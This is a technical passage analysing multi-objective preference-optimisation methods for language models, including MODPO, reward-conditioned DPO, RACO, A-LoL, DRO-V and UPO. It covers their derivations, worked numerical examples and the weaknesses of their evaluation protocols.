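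Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so an exact ranking can require 16 comparisons, whereas a scorer has to run only eight times. For 1,000 responses, the figures are about 8,530 comparisons and 1,000 scores. (The theorem uses $O$ notation, which expresses an upper limit, but the argument needs a lower one.)

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with scorers is uneven. Badrinath and colleagues show that a reward function can represent any ranking by defining the reward as 1 divided by the response's position in that ranking, so someone has to know the ranking before they can compute the reward. A scorer avoids the comparisons only because it already supplies the ranking. A developer who has a scorer can also use it to label as many pairs as they like, with no human work. Labels are expensive for overall human preference, where no formula exists, and UPO also learns this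 objective from chosen and rejected responses.

The argument also doesn't apply to MODPO's auxiliary objectives, because the loss includes their scores directly, through the margin, and uses binary labels only for the preference objective.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. A model has to generalise from that sample whether it learns from pairs or from scores, and the sorting argument doesn't address how well it will do so.

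### Conditioning on the score

MODPO changes how strongly each preference pair affects training. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep the loss as it is and change the prompts instead. They were concerned that DPO trains models to avoid rejected responses even when they are good. For example, if a dataset consists of one pair of responses, scored 9 and 8 out of 10, a model that fits it perfectly always gives the first response and never the second.

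In their method, each pair goes into the dataset twice. In one copy, the system prompt asks for a response with a score of 9, and the response that scored 9 is the chosen one. In the other copy, the system prompt asks for a score of 8, and the labels are swapped. Formally, the reward for a goal $g$ is

$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the response's score. This reward is highest when the score equals the goal. The developer trains on the doubled dataset with ordinary DPO. In use, the prompt always asks for the maximum score of 10, even if few or no responses in the data reached it.

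The method therefore depends on the model learning what the numbers mean. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the goal for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers, its length-adjusted win rate was 25.6 per cent with a goal of 6, 28.7 per cent with 8 and 31.2 per cent with 10. A model trained with plain DPO got 24.4 per cent when the prompt asked for a 10, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the result.

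Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the original dataset would leave the doubled dataset unchanged, so the human label affects training only if it affects the score. If the homework company used reading level as its only objective, training would ignore all its preference labels.

The company would need a goal with two numbers, one for overall quality and one for reading level. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with five-part goals, which included honesty and helpfulness, using scores from a reward model. They report its overall win rate, which doesn't show whether it could meet each objective separately. Asking for the top score on every objective may also mean asking for a combination that no response in the data has.

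A developer with only binary labels can get quality scores without a judge model by first training a model with plain DPO, then using $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the starting model as the score. In Zhang and colleagues' test, these scores worked about as well as scores from GPT-4.

### Conflicting gradients

A developer can also give each objective its own DPO loss and minimise the weighted sum of the losses. Zhou and colleagues used this as a baseline for MODPO. If the quality label and the reading-level label disagree on a pair, the model trains on both, each with its own weight, rather than on a single label that contradicts one of the objectives.

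A step that lowers the weighted sum can still make one of the objectives worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, try to prevent this with a method called RACO. At each step, RACO computes the gradient $g_i$ of each objective's loss and their weighted sum $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. It then applies a correction from conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method for training one model on several tasks. CAGrad searches near $g_0$ for the direction that most helps whichever objective would improve least. The solution gives each objective a coefficient $p_i$ in the correction. RACO clips each coefficient so that it can't exceed the developer's weight $w_i$, and the final direction is

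$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde{G}}{\|\tilde{G}\|}, \qquad \tilde{G} = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

For example, take a model with two parameters. The gradient for quality is (1, 0) with a weight of 0.8, and the gradient for conciseness is (−1, 1) with a weight of 0.2. The weighted sum is (0.6, 0.2). Its inner product is 0.6 with the quality gradient and −0.4 with the conciseness gradient, so a small step improves quality and worsens conciseness. With $c = 0.5$, the correction changes the direction to about (0.38, 0.42). The inner products become 0.38 and 0.05, so both objectives improve.

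Clipping matters when the correction mixes several gradients. If the coefficients are 0.3 for quality and 0.7 for conciseness, clipping leaves the first unchanged and reduces the second to 0.2, so the share of conciseness in the correction falls from 70 to 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues added this step because CAGrad tended to put too much weight on the objective that the developer cared about less.

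RACO provably converges to points where no small step can improve every objective at once. These are also critical points of the weighted loss (points where its gradient is zero), and every such critical point has this property, including those that ordinary gradient descent reaches. The result therefore shows that the correction does no harm in the limit, but evidence of any advantage over a plain weighted sum has to come from experiments.

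Weighted losses and RACO need a label for every objective, while MODPO and reward-conditioned DPO need scores.

| Method | Data for the preference objective | Data for each auxiliary objective |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | A label for each pair | A score for both responses |
| Reward-conditioned DPO | A quality score for both responses | A score for both responses |
| Weighted DPO losses | A label for each pair | A label for each pair |
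| RACO | A label for each pair | A label for each pair |

In MODPO, Zhou and colleagues train the reward models for the margin once and reuse them for every choice of weights, so a developer who changes the weights has to retrain only the language model. This contradicts Chen and colleagues, who criticise MODPO for requiring separate reward models for different weights.

The labels for RACO don't have to come from people. In an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, Chen and colleagues used human labels for quality, but for conciseness they used a rule that always prefers the shorter summary. The two labels contradicted each other in 60 per cent of the 92,858 examples. At the start of training, the two losses have exactly opposite gradients on such a pair, so no correction can produce a direction that improves both. A direction that helps both has to come from the remaining pairs, in which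 the better summary is also the shorter one. The rule also gives a summary that is one word shorter the same label as one that is half as long, whereas MODPO's margin would distinguish them.

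## Theory: reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset, and a loss that combines both

MODPO and the other methods in the previous section compare two responses to the same prompt. Offline reinforcement learning can train on single responses if each has a score. Suppose the homework company has run its scorers over the whole dataset and combined each response's scores into a total $R(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. Training should make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

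The company wants to raise the average score of the responses its own model will write, but other models and people wrote the responses in the dataset. Three earlier methods, A-LoL, aoPPO and DRO-V, deal with this mismatch in different ways. Badrinath and colleagues used them as baselines for UPO, which combines a score-weighted term with a preference loss.

### A-LoL: reweighting the data

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, start from the gradient of the average score and rewrite it as an average over the reference model's responses:

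$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; R(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The fraction is the importance weight. If the trained model is twice as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response counts double. Baheti and colleagues then use the responses in the dataset in place of the reference model's own, reasoning that supervised fine-tuning taught the reference model to imitate them.

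Their method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), replaces the score with the advantage $A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the score expected for the prompt. To estimate $V$, they attach a small network to the frozen reference model, have that model answer a set of validation prompts, and fit the network to the scores of those answers. The update direction is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right) A(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

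A-LoL discards every response with a negative advantage and, among the rest, samples those with larger advantages more often. On HH, Baheti and colleagues used only the chosen responses, and this filter removed about a third of them. It removed 48 per cent of a set of Reddit replies that users had downvoted.

### Why importance weights are fragile

The importance weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. For a 1,000-token response, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, if each token has become 1 per cent more likely, and about 0.00004 if each has become 1 per cent less likely.

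In practice some tokens become more likely and others less, but the product still varies widely. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The weights must average 1 over the reference model's responses, but half of them are below 0.007, and their variance is about 22,000. A few responses with huge weights would determine almost the entire update, and most batches would contain none of them.

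Baheti and colleagues found training unstable without clipping. Limits of 0.8 and 1.2 keep the weight from growing too large, but the clipped weight carries little information. A 1,000-token response reaches the upper limit if the probability of each token rises by an average of 0.018 per cent, so after a little training most long responses will have a weight of either 0.8 or 1.2. Clipping also doesn't stop the model from drifting. In PPO's loss, a token beyond the limit no longer contributes to the gradient, whereas in A-LoL the update continues with a multiplier of 1.2.

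Without the importance weight, A-LoL is close to supervised fine-tuning weighted by advantage, and the experiments suggest that this accounts for most of the improvement. Baheti and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter model on Reddit replies, using the sum of five scores, including fluency, safety and engagement, as the reward. On the downvoted replies, A-LoL raised the total from 2.87 to 3.14, and a version with every importance weight set to 1 reached 3.13. A version that clips a separate ratio for each token reached 3.18. Training and evaluation used the same scorers, so these results show that the optimisation worked, but not that people would prefer the replies.

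### aoPPO: adding the scores to offline PPO

For offline PPO with auxiliary objectives (aoPPO), Badrinath and colleagues add the auxiliary score to offline PPO's dummy reward of +1 or −1. They describe the method in words. With PPO's standard loss, and the reference model as the fixed point of comparison, it would be

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\, A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

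Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage computed from the combined reward. The comparison model stays fixed for the whole offline pass, so the clip limits the total change in each token's probability rather than the change in each round.

If the auxiliary score lies between 0 and 1, adding the two rewards gives a chosen response a total between 1 and 2 and a rejected one a total between −1 and 0. The chosen response therefore has the higher reward in every pair, however toxic or hard to read it is. The score still makes a difference, because a rejected response that is easy to read gets 0 and one that is hard to read gets −1. But if the expected reward is about 0.5, training pushes both down. A developer who wants the score to overrule some labels has to multiply it by more than 2.

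### DRO-V: fitting the log-ratio directly

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, avoid importance weights altogether. They use the same known optimum as DPO. For any reward $r$, the best model under the KL penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) - V^*(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

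$V^*(x)$ is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that DPO cancels by subtracting one response from another. With single responses nothing cancels, so direct reward optimisation with a value function (DRO-V) trains a second network, $V$, to estimate it. The equation holds for every response, whoever wrote it. The loss is half the average squared difference between its two sides. With $h(y)$ for the log-ratio as before, the error on one response is

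$$\delta = r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\, h(y)$$

Each step moves the model's parameters along $\delta\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ and the value network's along $\delta\, \nabla V(x)$. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the response scores 0.8, and the value network predicts 0.5. The target log-ratio is then $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, which makes the response about 1.35 times as likely as under the reference model. If the response becomes more likely than that, $\delta$ turns negative and the update lowers its probability. DPO has no such stopping point on a pair with a single fixed label.

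Long responses still cause problems, but less so than in A-LoL. If every token in a 1,000-token response is 1 per cent more likely, the log-ratio $h(y)$ is about 10, while the probability ratio is about 21,000. But 10 is still much larger than any score between 0 and 1, so the penalty can dominate the update. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the large gradients they measured with DRO-V to this penalty.

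The value function is essential here, whereas in on-policy training it only reduces noise. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, both with a score of 1. The model writes each half the time, but one makes up 90 per cent of the data. An update weighted by the raw score would push that response up nine times as often as the other, and the model would drift towards it even though both score the same. With $V(x) = 1$, both errors start at zero, so the model doesn't change. Richemond and colleagues prove a bound on the error that a wrong $V$ causes in the resulting model, and this bound shrinks to zero as the data comes to match what the model itself would write.

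They also prove that the loss has only one optimum if the data covers every response the reference model could produce, which no real dataset does. If each prompt appears once with one response, the value network could memorise every score exactly, and the loss would be zero with the language model unchanged. The language model then learns only if the value network fails to memorise the scores. If each prompt has two responses with different scores, a single value can't fit both.

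Richemond and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as a judge to compare T5 models trained with DRO-V and KTO on the UltraFeedback dataset. It preferred DRO-V in 63.4 per cent of comparisons between the 770-million-parameter models and in 57.5 per cent between the 3-billion-parameter ones. KTO had to reduce each score to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so part of the gap may come from the extra information in the scores.

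### Deriving UPO

Badrinath and colleagues begin with the same kind of joint objective as MODPO, but with the auxiliary advantage, weighted by $\alpha$, in place of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_p(x,y) + \alpha A(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Using the advantage instead of the score doesn't change the optimum, because $V(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. The optimum has the usual exponential form, which splits into two factors:

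$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta} A(x,y)\big)}_{\propto\; \pi_r^*(y \mid x)} \; \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r_p(x,y)\big)$$

The first factor, $\pi_r^*$, is the best model for the auxiliary objective alone. Preference training would therefore produce the joint optimum if it used $\pi_r^*$ as its reference model instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

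MODPO follows from the same objective by moving the scores into the margin. Badrinath and colleagues note this and depart from it, because they consider the margin insufficient in practice. They keep an ordinary preference loss, such as DPO's or KTO's, and add a second term that pulls the model towards $\pi_r^*$. That term is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the responses of the target model:

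$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_r^* \,\|\, \pi\big) = -\,\frac{1}{Z_r(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta} A(x,y)\big) \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big] + \text{const}$$

The constant doesn't depend on the trained model, and $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities of $\pi_r^*$ add up to 1. The reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r^*)$, averages over the trained model's own responses, so it would require either new samples or importance weights. Badrinath and colleagues choose the forward version to avoid both.

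Finally, they drop $Z_r(x)$ and average over the dataset instead of the reference model's responses. With a weight $\gamma$ on the new term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} \;-\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta} A(x,y)\big) \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The second term is supervised fine-tuning on both chosen and rejected responses, with more weight on those that score higher than expected. It differs from A-LoL without importance weights mainly in that it uses the exponential of the advantage, so it keeps responses with a negative advantage. The table shows how strongly each method changes the probability of a response, for A-LoL without its priority sampling.

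| Method | Multiplier on the gradient of the log-probability | Effect on a response with a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A-LoL | Clipped importance weight times $A$ | None |
| aoPPO | Token ratio times $A_t$, or zero beyond the limit | Lowers its probability, up to the limit |
| DRO-V | $A - \beta\, h(y)$ | Lowers its probability until $h(y) = A/\beta$ |
| UPO, auxiliary term | $\gamma \exp(\alpha A/\beta)$ | Raises its probability, with a small weight |

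UPO's multiplier depends only on the score and the value estimate, so it doesn't grow as the model moves away from the reference model. This is the main theoretical reason to expect steadier training than with A-LoL.

### The value head and expectile regression

UPO estimates $V(x)$ with a value head, a small three-layer network on top of the language model. It trains the head by expectile regression, a version of least squares that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. With $u = R(x,y) - V(x)$, the loss is

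$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|q - \mathbf{1}(u < 0)|\; u^2\,\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the head has overestimated the score and 0 otherwise. At $q = 0.5$ the loss weights both kinds of error equally, and $V(x)$ becomes the average score. At $q = 0.9$ it weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. If half the responses to a prompt score 0 and half score 1, $V(x)$ is then 0.9.

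In UPO, the choice of $q$ partly duplicates the choice of $\gamma$. When $\alpha/\beta = 5$, raising $V$ by 0.4 for every prompt multiplies every weight by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, which has the same effect as lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.07.

### The algorithm in steps

1. Run the scorers on every response in the dataset and combine the results into $R(x,y)$.
2. Attach the value head to the language model. Block its gradient from flowing back into the language model, so that training the head can't change the text.
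3. For each batch, compute the log-probability of each response under the trained model, and under the reference model if the preference loss needs it.
4. Compute the advantage $R(x,y) - V(x)$ and the weight $\exp(\alpha A/\beta)$, and treat the weight as a fixed number.
5. Add the preference loss, $\gamma$ times the weighted negative log-likelihood, and 0.1 times the expectile loss. Then update the language model and the value head.

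In the printed code, the weighted term is off for the first 100 steps while the value head learns to predict scores. No step generates text, and both loss terms use the same forward pass.

### A worked example, and the temperature

If $\alpha/\beta = 5$ and the expected score is 0.5, a response that scores 1 has an advantage of 0.5 and a weight of $e^{2.5} = 12.2$. A response that scores 0 has a weight of $e^{-2.5} = 0.08$. The first counts 148 times as much as the second, and this ratio does not depend on the expected score.

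The printed code multiplies the advantage by a single parameter, called the temperature, instead of by $\alpha/\beta$. Badrinath and colleagues list a "temperature term" of 0.5, which they identify with $\alpha$, but elsewhere they calculate with $\alpha/\beta = 5$. These values are consistent if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the code's temperature is 5. Someone who copied the listed 0.5 into the code would weight the better and worse responses almost equally. The table shows the ratio of the better response's weight to the worse one's in each case.

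| Responses compared | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total score of 1 against 0 | 148 | 1.65 |
| Safety of 1 against 0, where safety has a weight of 0.95 | 116 | 1.61 |
| Reading level of 1 against 0, where reading level has a weight of 0.05 | 1.28 | 1.03 |

The last two rows use the default weights from Badrinath and colleagues' experiments. Even with a multiplier of 5, the easiest text gets only 28 per cent more weight than the hardest. With these weights, UPO's extra term should select strongly against toxic responses but weight easy and hard ones almost equally, as plain supervised fine-tuning does. Any gain in readability could therefore come largely from imitating the dataset, which would offset the preference loss's drift towards harder text.

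The code also divides each response's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, which the derivation doesn't do. This can change which objective outweighs the other. In the pair from the previous section, the chosen response is hard to read and scores 0, while the rejected one is easy to read and scores 1. Suppose that DPO is the preference loss, $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and reading level is the only auxiliary objective. At the start of training, DPO pushes the easy response down with a strength of 0.05. The auxiliary term in the derived loss pushes it up with a strength of 6.1, which far outweighs DPO's push. But if the response has 200 tokens, the code reduces the auxiliary push to 0.03, and the easy response at first becomes less likely. DPO's push weakens as the model learns the label, while the auxiliary push stays about the same, so the two pushes cancel once the model predicts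 the label with a probability of about 70 per cent.

### Does UPO reach the joint optimum?

Badrinath and colleagues prove that the optimum of a closely related problem is $\pi^*$, the best model for both objectives. Their theorem uses the reverse KL divergence, whereas the algorithm uses the forward one. The theorem also treats the preference loss as if it only maximised the expected preference reward, but the optimum of DPO's loss already balances that reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

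For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model writes each of them half the time, $\beta$ is 1, and 80 per cent of people prefer the first response. Preference training alone would give that response a probability of 80 per cent. If the scorer favours it just as strongly, $\pi_r^*$ also gives it 80 per cent. In the joint optimum, the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so the first response has a probability of 94 per cent.

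UPO gives it 80 per cent. The DPO loss and the auxiliary term are both lowest at 80 per cent, so their sum is too, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Switching to the reverse KL divergence wouldn't help, because that term is also lowest at 80 per cent. MODPO, given the same mix of labels, would reach 94 per cent. If the first step in the theorem were valid and only the KL direction differed, the answer would be 91 per cent with equal weight on the two terms. In this example, the treatment of the preference loss therefore makes a larger difference than the KL direction.

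UPO is more accurately described as a weighted compromise between two losses, which can still be useful. When the labels and the scorer disagree equally strongly in this example, UPO with $\gamma = 1$ and the joint optimum both give 50 per cent. MODPO's advantage depends on having several labels for the same pair or on generalisation between pairs, while UPO's auxiliary term can directly raise the probability of a rejected response. But the theorem doesn't establish that UPO finds the best trade-off, so the case for UPO has to rest on experiments.

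### Dataset samples and the missing normaliser

The derivation averages over the reference model's responses, but the algorithm averages over the dataset. If every weight were 1, the auxiliary term would pull the model towards the dataset's mixture of chosen and rejected responses, including Reddit comments and other text that the reference model would rarely write. A-LoL makes the same substitution, but it is better justified on HH, where A-LoL trains only on the chosen responses that the reference model learned to imitate.

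Dropping $Z_r(x)$ also distorts how much weight each prompt gets. Badrinath and colleagues drop it because it doesn't depend on the language model's parameters, but it does differ between prompts. Suppose half the possible responses to one prompt score 0 and half score 1, while every response to another prompt scores 0.9. With $\alpha/\beta = 5$ and $V(x)$ equal to the average score, $Z_r(x)$ is about 6.1 for the first prompt and 1 for the second. The first prompt therefore gets about six times as much weight as the KL divergence would give it.

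The auxiliary term still has the same target for each individual prompt, but the balance between the auxiliary and preference objectives shifts towards the scorer on prompts where scores vary a lot. A developer may want this, since those are the prompts where the scores distinguish between responses. A developer who doesn't could replace the average score with $\frac{\beta}{\alpha} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\alpha R/\beta}\big]$, where the expectation is over the reference model's responses. This is a rescaled version of DRO-V's value function, and it makes $Z_r(x)$ exactly 1.

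### Bad responses and missing ones

The exponential weight is always positive, so the auxiliary term never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. In the worked example, a response that scores 0 still has a weight of 0.08, so the term still pushes its probability up. That probability can fall only if better responses take up more of the total or the preference loss lowers it.

This matters most for rare problems such as toxicity. Nearly all responses in Badrinath and colleagues' dataset count as safe, so they get similar weights, and the few unsafe ones get very small weights. The auxiliary term then works roughly like supervised fine-tuning on only the safe responses. It trains the model to imitate ordinary safe answers but doesn't directly penalize insults or threats. If people preferred the unsafe answer, the preference loss still trains the model to favor it.

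Using only positive weights makes training more stable, because a positively weighted likelihood has a finite optimum. Training that lowers the probability of responses can continue almost indefinitely unless a clip or a penalty stops it, since a log-probability has no lower limit. UPO gains this stability but gives up a direct signal against bad text.

Like other offline methods, UPO can't reinforce a response that isn't in the dataset. If every explanation of photosynthesis in the data is written for adults, the company has to rely on the model generalising from easy-to-read answers to other questions. The same restriction protects against flaws in the scorer. For example, the scorer might give a high score to six random one-syllable words, but UPO never rewards that response because it isn't in the dataset.

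Before training, the company could add responses by having the SFT model answer each prompt several times and then scoring the answers. The auxiliary term needs no human labels for these responses. They would also come from the reference model, as the derivation assumes, and the company would need to generate them only once.

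## How success is measured, and what the measures miss

Badrinath and colleagues compared UPO with other methods by scoring each trained model's answers on how often a judge model rated them above the dataset's answers, how toxic a classifier rated them, and how hard they were to read.

### The protocol behind the UPO results

The comparison covers Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. Badrinath and colleagues avoided newer families such as Gemma and Llama 3 because those models' developers had already made them safer, so the methods would have less to improve. This choice makes differences easier to detect, but the results are weak evidence of how much a method would improve a model that is already fairly safe.

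Each model answered 512 prompts sampled from the three datasets that supplied the training data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each answer with the dataset's chosen response, under instructions to pick the one that was more safe and helpful, "WITHOUT being unnecessarily long/complex". A model's score is the percentage of prompts on which its answer won. A score of 50 means the judge preferred the model's answers as often as the dataset's.

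Because this one question covers three qualities, a model can raise its score by becoming safer, more helpful or just shorter, and the score doesn't show which. Safety is also one of the auxiliary objectives, so the score doesn't measure the preference objective alone. The chosen responses also vary in quality. One in OpenAssistant is a rant about human stupidity, which almost any polite answer should beat.

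Badrinath and colleagues shuffled the order of the two responses, because judge models can favour a position. Shuffling turns that bias into noise but doesn't remove it. If the judge picked the first response regardless of quality in 20 per cent of cases, a model with a true win rate of 30 per cent would score $0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 50 = 34$, and all differences between models would shrink by a fifth.

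Written as formulas, the reading and safety rewards are:

$$r_{\text{read}}(y) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{9 - g(y)}{5},\, 0\right),\, 1\right), \qquad r_{\text{safe}}(y) = 1 - \max_i\, p_i(y)$$

Here $g(y)$ is the school grade level of the response, a consensus of several readability formulas from the Python library textstat. The $p_i(y)$ are toxic-bert's probabilities for its six categories. Training uses the combined score $R = 0.05\, r_{\text{read}} + 0.95\, r_{\text{safe}}$.

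An answer at seventh-grade level whose highest toxicity probability is 0.02 gets a reading reward of $(9-7)/5 = 0.4$, a safety reward of 0.98, and a combined score of $0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.951$. Rewriting it for fourth-graders would raise the score to 0.981. Going from ninth-grade to fourth-grade level raises the score only as much as lowering the highest toxicity probability by 0.053.

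Badrinath and colleagues report the average reading reward and the average grade level separately. The two can diverge because the reward stops at 0 above ninth grade, while the grade level has no upper limit. On the smallest Pythia model, plain SFT and a variant called conditional SFT had similar rewards (0.49 and 0.47), but their average grades were 7.4 and 9.3. The second average has a margin of error of ±3.2, so a few answers with extremely long sentences probably account for the gap in grades.

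### Counting safety violations

Most of the 512 prompts are harmless, so the main safety results use only the most unsafe 10 or 20 per cent. For each of these prompts, Badrinath and colleagues compared the toxic-bert probabilities of the model's answer and the chosen response in every category, and counted a violation whenever the answer's probability was more than 0.001 higher.

Under this rule, an answer with a 0.004 probability of being an insult counts as a violation if the chosen response has a probability of 0.002, although both are harmless. An answer with a probability of 0.90 does not count as a violation if the chosen response has 0.95. The count therefore measures how often a model is worse than the data, even trivially, rather than how often it is offensive. Badrinath and colleagues repeated the count on LLaMA-7B with a threshold of 0.1, which removes the trivial cases.

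The violation rates for different subsets of prompts are inconsistent. The LLaMA-7B SFT model has a rate of 30.4 per cent on the most unsafe fifth of the prompts but 2.65 per cent on the full set. That fifth alone would bring the overall rate to 6.1 per cent, even with no violations on the other prompts. The two results must come from different thresholds or counting rules, so the full-set rates can't serve as a baseline for the subset rates.

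The count also misses dangerous advice, because toxic-bert has no category for it. In one of Badrinath and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to take heroin. The UPO model answered that the drug is dangerous and illegal in some places, while the KTO model described injecting, sniffing and smoking it.

### Measuring trade-offs

Each pair of weights gives one point on a graph of safety against readability. To compare methods more broadly, Badrinath and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B with a range of weights and drew a Pareto front for each method. If one front lies entirely beyond another, then for any result of the second method, the first has a result at least as good on both objectives.

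Neither axis measures helpfulness, so a model that answered every question with "I'm not sure" would look almost perfectly safe and very easy to read. Fronts also favor lucky results, because they keep only the points that did best on the test prompts. A method with more settings or noisier results is more likely to produce a lucky point.

Hypervolume reduces a front to one number, the area (or volume, with three or more objectives) between the front and a fixed reference point. Suppose one model scores 0.5 for readability and 0.8 for safety, another scores 0.7 and 0.6, and the reference point is zero on both. The first model covers an area of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, and the second adds $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, so the hypervolume is 0.52. In a test that added brevity as a third objective, UPO had a hypervolume of 0.254 and DRO-V 0.174. These numbers depend on the reference point and the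 scale of each axis, and a method can gain hypervolume from extreme trade-offs that no developer would choose.

A developer also needs to know whether changing a weight changes the model. For each method, Badrinath and colleagues calculated the correlation between the weight on an objective and the resulting score:

| Method | Safety weight and safety score | Reading weight and reading score |
|---|---|---|
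| UPO | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| aoPPO | 0.53 | −0.24 |
| DRO-V | 0.11 | 0.00 |

For aoPPO, a higher reading weight went with slightly harder text. A high correlation doesn't mean the weight has a large effect. If the reading score rose steadily from 0.50 to 0.51 as its weight went from 0 to 1, the correlation would be 1. A correlation over few settings is also imprecise. With eleven, for example, it has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

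With more objectives, researchers commonly report an average, which can hide a failure on one of them. For example, scores of 10 and 10 have the same average as scores of 20 and 0. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the worst-objective reward, which is the lowest score on any objective. The paper compares ways of choosing which response pairs to label, using three models and three datasets with two to five objectives.

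The worst-objective reward is meaningful only if the objectives have comparable scales and a higher score is always better. One of the datasets, HelpSteer, scores responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity is the lowest score in all nine HelpSteer responses that Vu and colleagues print with their scores. The worst-objective reward on this dataset therefore probably measures the text's complexity, which a homework company would want to reduce.

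Vu and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each trained model with its starting point. Their method had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset but the highest win rate in only six. In the other three it trailed by 0.6, 0.7 and 1.4 points, so noise could explain the mismatch between reward and win rate.

### How the judge's instructions change the ranking

The AlpacaEval benchmark has its own judge prompt, which doesn't discourage length in the way that Badrinath and colleagues' prompt does. They ran both prompts on their evaluation data. For LLaMA-13B, the percentages of wins against the chosen response were:

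| Method | Prompt that discourages length | AlpacaEval's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 58.1 |
| UPO, based on DPO | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| UPO, based on KTO | 44.4 | 38.8 |
| DRO-V | 43.9 | 38.3 |

DPO ranks last under one prompt and first under the other, while the other three stay in the same order. UPO based on DPO leads plain DPO by 9.0 points under the first prompt and trails it by 9.2 under the second. Both gaps are too large to be sampling noise.

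The likely reason is that the DPO model's answers were on average more than three times as long as the chosen responses. Across the LLaMA-13B models, the correlation between average length and win rate under AlpacaEval's prompt was 0.90. It was still above 0.5 among models trained with KTO-based UPO or with DRO-V alone, whose answers were all close to the chosen responses in length.

A correlation between answer length and the judge's scores across models doesn't prove that the judge rewards length itself, since longer answers may also contain more useful information. A direct test is to pad or trim an answer and have the judge score it again. Length-adjusted win rates, which Zhang and colleagues used for reward-conditioned DPO, partly correct for length by estimating how a model would score if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

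The prompt that discourages length is also biased, because it favours answers about as long as those in the dataset. UPO tends to produce such answers because its auxiliary term trains the model to imitate the dataset's responses. I think the length penalty is fair for the Pythia models, where DPO and KTO often rambled. On Pythia-6.9B, about half of their answers were between 5 and 100 times as long as the chosen response. For LLaMA-13B, the right prompt depends on whether the developer's users want short answers.

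The judge's score is also a poor measure of whether the auxiliary objectives had any effect. Badrinath and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B with UPO but replaced the safety and reading scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. This model won 47.4 per cent of comparisons, slightly more than the one trained on the real scores. They present this as evidence that UPO tolerates noisy rewards. But UPO's advantage over plain KTO with this judge may not come from the scores at all, since supervised fine-tuning on randomly weighted responses did at least as well.

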